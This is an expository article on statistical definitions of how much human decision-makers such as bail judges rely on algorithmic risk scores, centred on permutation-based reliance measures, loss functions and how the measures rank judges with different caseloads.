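# Measuring how much human decision-makers rely on algorithmic predictions

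## What reliance means and what data can reveal it

Judges, doctors and admissions officers now often see a computer's prediction before they decide, such as the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, the chance that a patient has sepsis, or the probability that a university would admit an applicant. The person usually still makes the final decision. Reliance commonly means how much the prediction affects that decision, and researchers have tried to measure it since at least the early 1990s.

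The effect of a predictive tool depends on how much decision-makers rely on it, as well as on its accuracy. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that even a perfect predictor may change nothing if decision-makers ignore it. When decision-makers follow predictions closely, errors in the predictions become errors in their decisions.

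### A courtroom with a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, with or without conditions such as supervision, to set money bail, or to keep the defendant in jail. More than 60% of the population lives in places that use a risk assessment tool for these decisions, according to a 2019 count that Liu and colleagues cite. The tools estimate the chance that a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime.

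Imagine a county with several bail judges. Each hears a different list of defendants and sees a risk score next to each defendant's file. Assume the judges can only release or detain. Four quantities describe a case. The decision, D, is 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not. The prediction, S, is the risk score. The case information, X, is everything else on record that the judge may use, such as the charge, the defendant's age and any missed court dates. The outcome, Y, is what happens afterwards, such as whether the defendant turns up for trial. The tool forecasts Y, but reliance concerns the link between S and D, and a score can forecast outcomes very well without affecting anyone's decisions.

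Suppose Judge A has seen 50 defendants with a score of 7 and one missed court date, and released 20 of them. Counting release as 1 and detention as 0, her average decision for that kind of case is 0.4. This is a conditional average because it covers only cases that share certain features. The decision function, f(s, x), gives the judge's average decision for every prediction s and case information x. It summarizes her decisions without describing how she thinks.

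A loss function measures how wrong a guess is. Squared loss, a common choice, is the square of the difference between the guess and the decision. If the guess is 0.4 for each of those 50 cases, the loss is 0.36 when Judge A releases and 0.16 when she detains, or 0.24 on average. No other single guess gives a lower average, so 0.24 measures how much of her behaviour in these cases the score and the file leave unexplained.

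Neither idea involves cause and effect. The causal effect of the score in a single case is the difference between Judge A's actual decision and the one she would have made about the same defendant if the screen had shown a 3 instead of a 7. The second decision is a counterfactual, and nobody can observe it because the hearing takes place once, with one score. Researchers instead use averages over many cases, and they then need some reason to believe that defendants with low scores and those with high scores were otherwise alike. In an ordinary court they are not, because defendants who score 3 tend to have shorter records than those who score 7, and the judge sees those records as well as the score.

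### Four meanings of reliance

The oldest approach comes from research on advice between people, which calls the person who must decide the "judge" and the other person the adviser. Reliance here is a shift from the judge's first opinion towards the advice. A bail judge who puts the risk of a missed court date at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 25% has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists this fraction, the weight of advice, among the standard measures and notes that it suits both numerical estimates and yes-or-no answers.

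A second meaning of reliance covers only disagreements. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it as the probability that a person ends with the algorithm's answer when it differed from their own. They exclude cases of agreement because relying on the algorithm and not relying on it then lead to the same answer. This measure, the adoption rate on disagreement, has no category for the judge who settled on 25%, since that was neither her own figure nor the tool's. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, explicitly accept this restriction and use "reliance" only for interactions that end in one of the two original predictions. Applying the measure to a risk score also requires a cut-off that turns the score into an answer, either release or detain.

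The third meaning does not involve a first judgement. Vebman (2024), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, treats reliance as how much an outsider's ability to predict the decisions depends on knowing a particular variable. His measure is the prediction error after shuffling the variable, which replaces each case's value with one from another case. Vebman meant the measure for any variable a decision-maker might use, such as a defendant's sex, so it also applies to an algorithm's score.

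The last meaning of reliance is causal. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ask in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* how much the chance of a favourable decision rises when the decision-maker sees a more favourable prediction for the same individual. If judges would release 40% of defendants when shown the better score and 30% when shown the worse one, the score effect is 10 percentage points. The effect can be negative if people react against the tool. The definition doesn't require a standard for correct decisions, so it can be used in university admissions, where no such standard exists.

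### One judge, several answers

In a hypothetical month, Judge A hears 100 defendants, 50 with low scores and 50 with high scores. The tool recommends releasing the first group and detaining the second. Before seeing the recommendations, she would release 45 of the low scorers and 10 of the high scorers, so she disagrees with the tool in 15 cases. After seeing them, she changes her mind in three of those cases, releasing one more low scorer and detaining two more high scorers.

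The tool has changed 3 of her 100 decisions. Her adoption rate on disagreement is 3 in 15, or 20%. An outsider who knows only the scores can guess 88 of her 100 decisions correctly, compared with 54 for someone who always guesses "release". This accuracy mostly reflects that she reads the same files as the tool and draws similar conclusions, although it makes her look heavily reliant on it. The outsider would have guessed 85 correctly even if she had not seen the scores.

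The score effect is harder to estimate because it depends on hearings that never took place. Her decisions that month are consistent with either of two assumptions. If only those 15 cases were close enough for the score to matter, she would have released 56 people had everyone scored low and 53 had everyone scored high, an effect of 3 points. If she would instead have changed her decision one time in five when the score went against it, the figures are 64 and 44, an effect of 20 points.

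Judge C follows the score without opening the file, but C's list contains 98 low scorers and only two high scorers. Always guessing "release" gets 98 of C's decisions right, and knowing the scores adds just two. Changing the score would flip every decision. C therefore relies on the tool far more than A when measured by the score effect, but much less when measured by the gain in predictability. Vebman points out more generally that a variable may have a large effect on a hypothetical case and still matter little for the typical one. The caseload, meaning the mix of predictions and case information a judge faces, affects the third measure independently of the judge's habits.

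A small score effect is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues observe that it may come from people who give the score little weight, or from people who give it considerable weight but ignore modest differences. A judge may treat a 6 and a 7 alike but respond very differently to a 2 and a 9. An effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs of scores it compares.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

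*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. People often have one without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time and reducing workload as reasons to rely that have little to do with trust, and a judge with forty hearings in one morning may follow a score she thinks poorly of. Trust is an attitude, so asking judges how much they trust the tool is a poor substitute for looking at their decisions.

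Researchers can measure how often decision-makers adopt an algorithm's predictions without knowing whether that level of reliance is appropriate. In Guo and colleagues' framework, the appropriate level is the rate at which an ideal decision-maker, who draws the best conclusions from the same information, would adopt the predictions. Over-reliance is a rate above that level, and under-reliance is a rate below it.

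Much of the literature does not separate the two. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and found no agreed terminology. Ten of the experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which checks whether the final decision followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Under that view, a person who was wrong at first, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as over-relying, even though the advice may not have changed the decision. Another ten used a newer scheme that counts only cases where the person and the tool initially disagreed, and two measured whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Raees and Papangelis class simple agreement and switching rates as measures of reliance alone, since neither takes correctness into account.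 Even these measures are not fully standardized. The review's text describes the switch fraction as a share of decisions, but its formula divides by initial disagreements. For Judge A, the first definition gives 3% and the second gives 20%.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and 20 recorded a first decision before showing the advice. These definitions were developed in laboratories, where the researcher knows both the person's first answer and the right one. Researchers studying bail decisions know neither. When a judge detains a defendant, they can't observe whether he would have missed his court date, so they can't tell whether detention was necessary. When a judge releases a defendant who has a 10% risk of failing to appear, the release was not necessarily a mistake even if the defendant does fail to appear. Liu and colleagues insist that any standard of appropriate reliance allow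 for what the decision-maker could have known at the time.

How much reliance is appropriate also depends on values. Vebman sketches a loss function for bail that assigns a loss of 1 to detaining someone who would have appeared and a loss of λ, which policymakers have to set, to releasing someone who would not. If p is the chance of a missed appearance, detention has the lower expected loss when 1 − p is less than λp, that is, when p exceeds 1/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 20% when λ is 4. Two officials who accept the same 30% prediction can therefore disagree about whether the judge should release, and so about how much the judge should rely on a tool with a fixed cut-off.

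### What each kind of data can show

Which meaning a researcher can study depends largely on what someone wrote down, or was able to vary.

| Data available | Meaning it can address | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and scores | Predictability from the score, in a crude form | Judge and tool may respond to the same facts |
| Decisions, scores and case information | Predictability from the score alongside the file | Unrecorded facts, and few cases with the same file but different scores |
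| Accidental or randomised changes in the score | Score effect | Covers only the cases and scores that the change touched |
| Judgements before and after the prediction | Shift from the first judgement; adoption rate on disagreement | Courts rarely record a first judgement |

Controlling for case information is the obvious remedy for the coincidence that made Judge A look so reliant on the score, but it has limits. Most tools compute the score from recorded facts by a fixed rule. Suppose the inputs are age, charge and missed court dates. If X contains all three, every defendant with the same X has the same score. The data then lack overlap, the condition that the combinations of prediction and case information being compared could occur in reality. Leaving an input out of X restores some variation in the score, but that variation comes from a fact the judge can read for herself. She may also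 respond to things no database contains, such as the defendant's demeanour.

Researchers can get around this by finding or creating differences in the score that have nothing to do with the defendant. A court may adopt a tool or change its rules on a known date, so researchers can compare decisions before and after, though other reforms often take effect at the same time. Where the decision depends on a cut-off, they can compare defendants just above and just below it, who are nearly alike, but the result applies only near the cut-off.

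Randomisation gives stronger evidence, but the effect it measures depends on what is randomised. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a lottery determined whether the judge saw a risk score at all, which bears on the effect of having a score. That differs from the effect of seeing a 3 instead of a 7. Lee and colleagues get closer to this second effect by randomly choosing which of two similarly accurate models supplies the score. Cases with the same file can then receive different scores, which doesn't happen in ordinary records. The design also avoids deliberately showing some people's files with a worse score, which Lee and colleagues regard as ethically impermissible, because neither model is known to be inferior.

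Judgements recorded before and after a person sees the prediction are the only data that show directly what that person thought without the tool. Collecting them requires asking for each decision twice, which is easy in an experiment but awkward in a courtroom. A judge who has just committed to an answer may also defend it more stubbornly than one who sees the case file and the score together.

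## A definition based on shuffling the prediction

Vebman measures a person's reliance on a variable as the error in predicting their decisions after shuffling that variable. This requires only ordinary records of decisions, scores and files. If shuffling the scores makes a judge's decisions much harder to predict, her decisions were closely tied to the scores. The procedure comes from machine learning, where researchers have used it since 2001 to identify which inputs matter in a computer model.

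### From random forests to human decisions

A random forest is a prediction model that combines the answers of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. Forests often predict well, but nobody can tell which variables matter by reading a thousand trees. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman suggested a way to measure a variable's importance. For each tree, the computer takes the cases outside the tree's sample, shuffles the variable's values among them, and runs the altered cases through the tree again. Shuffling keeps the same values overall but removes the variable's information about individual cases. Breiman measured importance as the percentage by which the error rate then rose.

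Breiman tried it on the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, using a random forest to predict each member's party. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error rate, and that vote alone predicted party about as well as all 16 together. In diabetes data, variable 8 ranked second in importance, after variable 2. But a forest using only variable 2 had an error rate of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, because the two carried some of the same information. Breiman noted that two identical variables would both look important, although a model that has one of them gains nothing from the other. Risk scores raise the same difficulty because they largely repeat information in the file.

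Breiman called his approach "only a beginning", and for years the procedure had no agreed definition. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, used a precise definition, the rise in expected squared error when an independent copy replaces the variable and the model is the true conditional average. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, still found three versions of the measure in popular software packages and proved that they converge to different quantities as the data grow.

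In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) extend the idea to any prediction model and any loss function, and call it "model reliance". Model reliance is the expected loss after shuffling divided by the ordinary loss, so a value of 1 means no reliance and 2 means shuffling doubles the loss. To calculate the loss after shuffling, they average over every way of combining one case's value with another case's remaining data, rather than using one random reordering.

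They applied their definition to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool with a secret formula. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they studied models that predicted the COMPAS score with an error at most about 10% higher than a reference model's. Shuffling race and sex together raised these models' error by at most 56%. Shuffling age, the number of priors and whether the charge was a felony raised it by 77% to 261%. These figures describe what the score depends on and don't measure how much judges rely on it.

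Vebman, in a paper dated 2023 and posted in 2024, extended shuffling from models to people. A judge can't process the same case twice with different inputs, as a computer model can, so Vebman shuffles the inputs to the judge's decision function instead. The judge never sees a shuffled score, and her recorded decisions don't change. Vebman's examples of variables to shuffle include a student's race and a lawyer's gender. The definition here shuffles the algorithm's prediction.

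### The decision function, reliance and the baseline

Draw a case at random from one judge's caseload. As before, D is the decision, S the score and X the case information, so the decision function is

f(s, x) = E[D | S = s, X = x],

where E stands for an average and the bar limits it to cases with score s and case information x. Now draw a second case independently from the same caseload and keep only its score, S′. High and low values are as common for S′ as for S, but S′ has no connection with the first case. Finally, choose a loss function L(d, g), which gives the loss from guessing g when the decision is d. Reliance is the expected loss when the guess uses the shuffled score:

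r = E[L(D, f(S′, X))].

Baseline reliance is the expected loss when the guess uses the case's own score:

b = E[L(D, f(S, X))].

The baseline is above zero whenever the judge decides differently in cases that look the same on record, perhaps because she responds to a defendant's demeanour or is inconsistent. r includes that error too, so r alone is a poor measure of reliance. A judge who tosses a coin in every case has an r of 0.25 under squared loss, all of it baseline. Her reliance above baseline, r − b, is zero, which is correct because she ignores the prediction. Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio r/b, which can rank people differently.

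Suppose a tool marks defendants as unfavourable (0) or favourable (1), equally often, and the file contains nothing else. The judge releases 20% of defendants marked 0 and 80% of those marked 1. After shuffling, the four combinations of original and shuffled prediction are equally likely.

| Own score | Shuffled score | Guess | Actual release rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
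| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The average of the last column is r = 0.34. Without shuffling, only the top and bottom rows can occur, so b = 0.16, and reliance above baseline is 0.18.

Someone who had never seen the scores would guess 0.5 every time, with an expected error of 0.25. Shuffling the scores raises the error further, to 0.34, because a wrong score is more misleading than no score. Compared with the original error of 0.16, shuffling adds 0.18, exactly twice the 0.09 added by removing the scores. This factor of two holds whenever the score is independent of the case information, as Bénard and colleagues point out for permutation importance.

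### When reliance equals the baseline

Vebman's Proposition 6 states that, under squared loss, r is never smaller than b. The two are equal exactly when the judge's average decision does not depend on the score once the case information is fixed.

The proof considers an observer who guesses the decision from the real score, the shuffled score and the file. Under squared loss, the best guess is the average decision given all three. The shuffled score came from an unrelated case and adds no information, so the best guess is f(S, X), with error b. The observer could instead guess f(S′, X), with error r, so r ≥ b. The best guess is unique except on combinations that have zero probability, so r can equal b only if f(S, X) and f(S′, X) are the same. If exchanging one score for another never changes the average decision, that average depends on the file alone. The converse needs overlap, since otherwise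 f(S′, X) may refer to combinations of score and file that never occur.

The argument depends on the loss function. For instance, if a judge releases certain cases 40% of the time, the best guess for them under absolute loss is 0, and 0.2 does better than the true average of 0.4, so a shuffled score can reduce the error. Vebman cites this as a reason to be cautious about using b as a baseline with arbitrary losses, as Fisher and colleagues do.

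Proposition 6 also concerns only averages. If a judge set bail at $5,000 for every low scorer, and at either nothing or $10,000 with equal probability for every high scorer, the score would affect the judge's decisions, but r would equal b. Yes-or-no decisions don't have this problem, because the average determines the whole distribution.

For such decisions, r = b is equivalent to conditional statistical parity, a fairness criterion from machine learning. This criterion requires decisions to be independent of a sensitive attribute, such as race, among people with the same legitimate attributes. Fisher and colleagues had described their measure only as related to this criterion, and Vebman proved the equivalence. In his admissions example, evidence that r exceeds b for race would be evidence that admissions officers rely on race.

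When a risk score replaces race, equality means that defendants with identical files have the same chance of release whatever their scores. That result might disappoint a court that introduced the tool to influence decisions. The choice of case information matters in both settings. Fisher and colleagues warn that the parity criterion becomes superficial if the list of legitimate attributes is too long. Similarly, adding more of the tool's inputs to the case information X leaves less for the score to explain.

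### What squared loss measures

Under squared loss, reliance above baseline has a simple form:

r − b = E[(f(S, X) − f(S′, X))²].

The derivation starts by writing the error after shuffling as the sum of two parts, D − f(S, X) and f(S, X) − f(S′, X). Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The square of the first part averages to b. The product averages to zero, because D − f(S, X) averages to zero for every combination of score and file, and S′ comes from an unrelated case. Subtracting b therefore removes the judge's inconsistency and leaves the mean squared change in her average decision when another defendant's score replaces the real one. Gregorutti and colleagues use the same steps in their proof for random forests.

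The formula becomes simpler still if the score has the same effect in every file, so that f(s, x) = βs + h(x) for some function h. Here β is the change in the release rate for each extra point of score. The file's contribution cancels, and since the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance,

r − b = 2β²Var(S).

In the example, β is 0.6 and the variance of the score is 0.25, which again gives 0.18.

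Squaring removes the direction of the response. A judge who released 80% of the unfavourable group and 20% of the favourable group would also have a reliance above baseline of 0.18, despite doing the opposite of what the tool suggests. An analyst has to look at f itself to tell the two judges apart. Squaring also means that a judge who responds twice as strongly gets a figure four times as high.

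The variance term depends on the mix of scores in the caseload. Judge A from the earlier example released 46 of 50 low scorers and 8 of 50 high scorers, so her release rates for the two groups differed by 0.76. Judge C followed the score in every case but saw 98 low scorers and two high scorers. If the scores are the only information on record, r − b is 0.289 for Judge A and 0.039 for Judge C. The measure is low for Judge C because a shuffled score is nearly always the same as the real one.

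The formula has a causal version when the score has two values. It requires that, among defendants with the same case information, the score be unrelated to how the judge would have decided under either value. Fisher and colleagues show that under this assumption and overlap, model reliance depends on the size of the causal effects and on how much they vary between subgroups. In their result, r − b equals the variance of the score multiplied by the sum of two averages, which are the average squared score effects among defendants with each value.

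Opposite effects therefore don't cancel. Suppose a favourable score raises the release rate by 30 percentage points for young defendants and lowers it by 30 for older ones. If the two groups are equally large, and favourable and unfavourable scores are equally common in each, the average score effect is zero but r − b is 0.045.

### Measuring reliance in bits

Squared loss treats a change in the release rate from 1% to 6% in the same way as a change from 50% to 55%. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for predicted probabilities, gives the first change more than six times the weight. It is

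L(d, g) = −d log g − (1 − d) log(1 − g).

The formula in Vebman's Example 7 omits the minus sign, so as written it gives better guesses higher losses. Losses are in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A guess of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits if the judge releases and 2.32 bits if she detains. In the example with release rates of 0.2 and 0.8, b is 0.72 bits and r is 1.32 bits, so reliance above baseline is 0.60 bits.

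This difference is an average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. For two probabilities of release, p and q, the divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It gives the extra bits needed, on average, to record decisions that follow p with a code designed for q. To find r − b, subtract the two losses for a single case. Given the real score, the shuffled score and the file, the average decision is f(S, X), and putting this average in place of D gives

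r − b = E[KL(f(S, X) ‖ f(S′, X))].

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two probabilities are the same. The conclusion of Proposition 6 therefore holds for cross-entropy too.

Vebman's Example 7 contains a different divergence. It begins with an observer who has read the file but not the score, and whose best estimate of the release probability is m(X) = E[D | X]. The entropy H(D | X) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains for this observer, in bits. Vebman splits r into that entropy and the cost of using a shuffled score:

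r = H(D | X) + E[KL(m(X) ‖ f(S′, X))].

In the example, these terms are 1 bit and 0.32 bits. The second is well below the 0.60 bits of reliance above baseline, because the baseline is the uncertainty that remains after reading both the file and the real score, H(D | S, X). Subtracting it gives

r − b = I(D; S | X) + E[KL(m(X) ‖ f(S′, X))],

where I(D; S | X) = H(D | X) − H(D | S, X) is the conditional mutual information between decision and score. This is the number of bits that the real score adds for someone who already has the file, and here it is 0.28. Vebman remarks later in the paper that r − b under cross-entropy "equals the KL divergence". That is correct for the divergence between the probabilities under the real and the shuffled score, but the one in his Example 7 is too small by the conditional mutual information.

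Cross-entropy has a practical drawback when a decision-maker follows a tool very closely. Judge C releases every low scorer and detains every high scorer, so the guess after shuffling sometimes gives zero probability to what happened. This makes the loss infinite, however rarely it occurs. For the same mistake, the squared loss is 1.

### Counting the cost of mistakes

Vebman offers a third loss function to show whether a judge's use of the score does any good, which squared errors and bits don't show. It uses the bail costs introduced earlier: 1 for a needless detention and λ for a release that ends in a missed appearance. If p is the chance that a defendant with a given score and file would miss court, decision d has an expected cost of (1 − d)(1 − p) + λdp. The loss is the cost of the guess made with a shuffled score minus the cost of the judge's real decision. Reliance, r, is the average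 cost she avoids by responding to real scores instead of shuffled ones. It is positive if her use of the score lowers the average cost of her decisions and negative if it raises it. The baseline is zero because her departures from f average out for every combination of score and file.

In the two-score example, with λ = 1 and missed-appearance rates of 10% in the favourable group and 60% in the unfavourable group, the judge's decisions have an average loss of 0.35 per case. With shuffled scores she would release half of each group, for an average loss of 0.50, so r is 0.15. For the contrary judge, who mostly releases the unfavourable group, r is −0.15. Squared loss gives 0.18 for both judges.

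The utility-based figure, though, measures benefit rather than dependence. It can be zero for a judge who responds strongly to the score if her helpful and harmful responses cancel out. Computing it also requires an agreed value of λ and an estimate of p, even for the defendants the judge detained.

### Other ways to shuffle

Drawing S′ from the whole caseload can pair a defendant with a spotless record with the score of someone who has missed ten court dates. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) compares this to asking a model about pregnant men. Flexible models have to extrapolate to such cases, and often do it badly. In a simulation with known effects, shuffling ranked two strongly correlated variables above three others with the same coefficients when the model was a random forest or neural network, but ranked them correctly when it was linear. Shuffling the inputs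 of the true function also gave the right order, so the error came from the fitted models.

An alternative is to draw S′ only from cases with the same case information. Fisher and colleagues call the result conditional, or "core", model reliance, and Vebman mentions it as a variant of his definition. It measures reliance only on the information in the score that the case file doesn't already contain. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same judge. Suppose that half of defendants have favourable scores and half have clean records, and that 90% of those with clean records have favourable scores, compared with 10% of the others. The judge releases 10% of defendants with an unfavourable score and a blemished record. A favourable score adds 60 percentage points to the release rate, and a clean record adds 20. Ordinary shuffling gives a reliance above baseline of 0.18. Shuffling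 within each type of record gives 0.065, because defendants with the same type of record mostly have the same score.

The lower figure is twice the variance in the judge's average decisions that the score still accounts for once the record is fixed. Statisticians call this variance the unnormalised total Sobol index. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) establish its link to conditional importance in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*. With ordinary shuffling, the link is guaranteed only if the variables are independent, as *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) also explains. Otherwise, as Bénard and colleagues show for random forests, the result includes a component that grows with the dependence between variables. In the bail example, that component makes up 0.058 of the 0.18.

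Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Ordinary shuffling measures how much the judge's average decision varies across all the scores in her caseload, while conditional shuffling measures how much it varies across only the scores that similar defendants receive. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues more generally that each way of disturbing a variable defines its own index and ranking, so comparing the values directly makes little sense.

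Conditional reliance is harder to estimate because few defendants match exactly when files are detailed. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the score from the file and exchanging only the unexplained remainders between cases, which works if those remainders are independent of the file. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the method correctly identifies variables that add nothing if either the model of the decisions or the model of how the variable depends on the others is valid. If the file fully determines the score, however, conditional shuffling changes nothing, and reliance above baseline is zero even for a judge who copies the score every time. No estimation method can solve this problem.

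Vebman's other variant gives every case the same score, choosing whichever value produces the largest expected loss. This worst-case measure depends much less on how common each score is. Under squared loss, it is 0.39 for Judge A and 0.98 for Judge C, whose decisions would look almost entirely wrong to someone who assumed that every defendant had scored high. By this measure, C is far more reliant than A, the reverse of their order under r − b. But one extreme score that almost nobody receives can determine the result, and the data provide the least evidence about how a judge responds to such scores.

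## Which rankings of decision-makers the definitions preserve

Raw reliance, r, is a poor way to tell which judge in a court relies most on the risk score, because each judge has her own baseline, b, and hears different cases. Vebman proposes comparing people by cross-distribution reliance and proves that, under one condition, this measure ranks them in the same order as r − b.

Three new judges, again labelled A, B and C, work in a court where favourable and unfavourable scores are equally common and unrelated to anything in the file. Judges A and B ignore the file. Judge A releases 22% of defendants with unfavourable scores and 46.5% of those with favourable ones. Judge B releases 6.8% and 38.4%. Judge C decides mostly from the file. In 8% of files, she releases the defendant if the score is favourable and detains him if it isn't. In the rest, she ignores the score and applies a fixed rule,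 which she breaks 2.2% of the time.

Under squared loss, r is 0.24 for judge A, 0.20 for B and 0.06 for C. A ranks first, but 0.21 of her 0.24 is baseline. The baseline is 0.15 for B and only 0.02 for C, who is very predictable.

### Shuffling the score for one judge in a group

Vebman solves this by treating all n judges as one combined decision-maker. One case is drawn for each judge, giving judge i a decision Dᵢ, a score Sᵢ and case information Xᵢ. Judge i's decision function is fᵢ. An observer guesses all n decisions at once, and a group loss function turns the lists of decisions and guesses into a single number.

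Judge k's cross-distribution reliance, Rₖ, is the expected group loss when only her score is shuffled. The guess for her becomes fₖ(S′ₖ, Xₖ), where S′ₖ is the score from another case in her own caseload, while the guess for every other judge i is still fᵢ(Sᵢ, Xᵢ). If the group has only one member, Rₖ equals r. The definition applies whether the judges hear separate cases, as in bail hearings, or the same case, as when several Supreme Court justices question one advocate.

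Vebman's Proposition 10 covers group losses that are sums of individual losses:

group loss = L₁(D₁, g₁) + L₂(D₂, g₂) + … + Lₙ(Dₙ, gₙ),

where gᵢ is the guess for judge i. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each judge's term can stand alone. Judge k's guess uses a shuffled score, so her term is rₖ. Every other guess uses the real score, so each of those terms is the judge's baseline, bᵢ. Therefore

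Rₖ = rₖ + the baselines of everyone except k.

Let T be the total of all n baselines, including judge k's. The baselines of everyone else then add up to T − bₖ, which gives

Rₖ = (rₖ − bₖ) + T.

T is the same whichever judge's score the analyst shuffles, so R and r − b rank the judges in the same order and give the same gap between any two of them. The proof doesn't require squared loss or r ≥ b. The judges also don't need to have heard the same cases, because each term involves only one judge.

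For the three judges, T is 0.38.

| Judge | r | b | r − b | Cross-distribution reliance, R | r/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 1.14 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 3.00 |

Raw r ranks the judges A, B, C, while both r − b and R rank them B, C, A. Judge A drops from first to last because r − b and R don't count her inconsistency as reliance.

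The main practical benefit of r − b is that an analyst can calculate it from each judge's record separately, without computing R, as Vebman does for Supreme Court justices. It is also easier to interpret than R. Most of R consists of other people's noise, so R values of 0.43 and 0.42 look almost equal, although r − b is a quarter higher for B than for C. In real records, a gap of 0.01 might be only sampling error.

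### Difference or ratio

Proposition 10 supports subtracting the unshuffled loss, b, as a baseline, not dividing by it. Vebman writes that the proposition "rigorously justifies" how Fisher and colleagues normalise reliance, but they use the ratio r/b, which ranks the three judges C, B, A. Vebman himself subtracts the baseline in his analysis of the justices, and he complains elsewhere in the paper that the ratio needlessly complicates comparisons within one person's data.

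The proposition yields the ratio only with unusual weights, and nothing in the proof justifies choosing them. If the group loss divides each judge's loss by that judge's own baseline, every baseline becomes 1 and every r becomes r/b, so R ranks the judges by the ratio. In this example, an error in predicting Judge C would then count about ten times as much as an equal error in predicting Judge A, only because C is more consistent.

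Noise unrelated to the score can lower the ratio r/b while leaving the difference r − b unchanged. Suppose Judge C starts to break her rule more often in the files where she ignores the score, and her baseline b rises from 0.02 to 0.14. Her r rises by the same amount, to 0.18, so r − b is still 0.04. Her ratio falls from 3.00 to 1.29, which puts her below Judge B, even though she uses the score exactly as before. The ratio therefore measures the score's influence relative to a judge's unpredictability, which may be of interest but isn't what people usually mean when they ask who relies more on a tool.

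Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio so that results would be comparable across problems whose outcomes have different scales. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) repeats this argument and adds that estimates of the ratio become unstable when the unshuffled loss is close to zero. For example, if the data understated both Judge C's r and her b by 0.01, her ratio would come out as 5 instead of 3, while the difference would still be 0.04. If a judge's baseline is exactly zero, the ratio is infinite even if the score affects one decision in a thousand.

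Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is more stable in such cases and that its statistical properties are easier to work out. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) also uses the difference and points out a further advantage. The same fitted model produces the predictions before and after shuffling, so if there is overlap, part of the model's error appears in both losses and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

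### Comparisons that are safe

For a single judge, r, r − b and r/b all rank variables in the same order. The baseline b is calculated without shuffling, so it is the same for every variable, and subtracting it from every r or dividing every r by it doesn't change their order. Suppose shuffling missed court dates instead of the score gives Judge C an r of 0.30. Missed court dates then rank above the score on r (0.30 against 0.06), r − b (0.28 against 0.04) and r/b (15 against 3). For the rankings to match, the decision function must include the same variables each time and the loss must stay the same. The ratio also needs a baseline above zero.

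The proof of Proposition 10 also works if the analyst shuffles a different variable for each judge, so the analyst can say that Judge C relies more on missed court dates (0.28) than Judge B does on the score (0.05). Vebman wanted his framework to allow such comparisons. Regression coefficients don't allow them, since one may be per missed court date and another per point of score. Reliance is measured in the units of the loss, so it stays the same if a 1-to-10 score is relabelled as 10 to 100.

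Adding a judge to the group doesn't change the order of the others. If a fourth judge has an r of 0.25 and a baseline of 0.19, the total of the baselines rises to 0.57. Cross-distribution reliance becomes 0.60 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.61 for C, and the new judge ranks first with 0.63. The original three are still in the order B, C, A, but each of their values has risen by 0.19, so values of R from groups with different members are not comparable.

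### Different caseloads

Subtracting the baseline removes each judge's noise but not the influence of her caseload, since the variance of her scores remains in the formula 2β²Var(S). Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and have the same effect in every file. Judge G has a slope, β, of 0.5, and the scores in her caseload have a standard deviation of 0.1. Judge H has a slope of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Reliance above baseline is

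- 2 × 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.005 for G;
- 2 × 0.3² × 0.2² = 0.0072 for H.

Judge H ranks higher, although Judge G responds more strongly to the same change in the score. G's figure would be 0.02 if her caseload were as varied as H's.

Statisticians who compare hospitals know this problem well. A common index divides a hospital's deaths by the number expected for its mix of patients and multiplies by 100. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) describes two imaginary hospitals where any given patient would have the same chance of dying in either, 3% if urgent and 4% if non-urgent. The expected rates are 6% and 2%. Because their patient mixes differ, the hospital with 20% urgent patients scores 136, which looks bad, while the one with 80% scores 61, which looks excellent.

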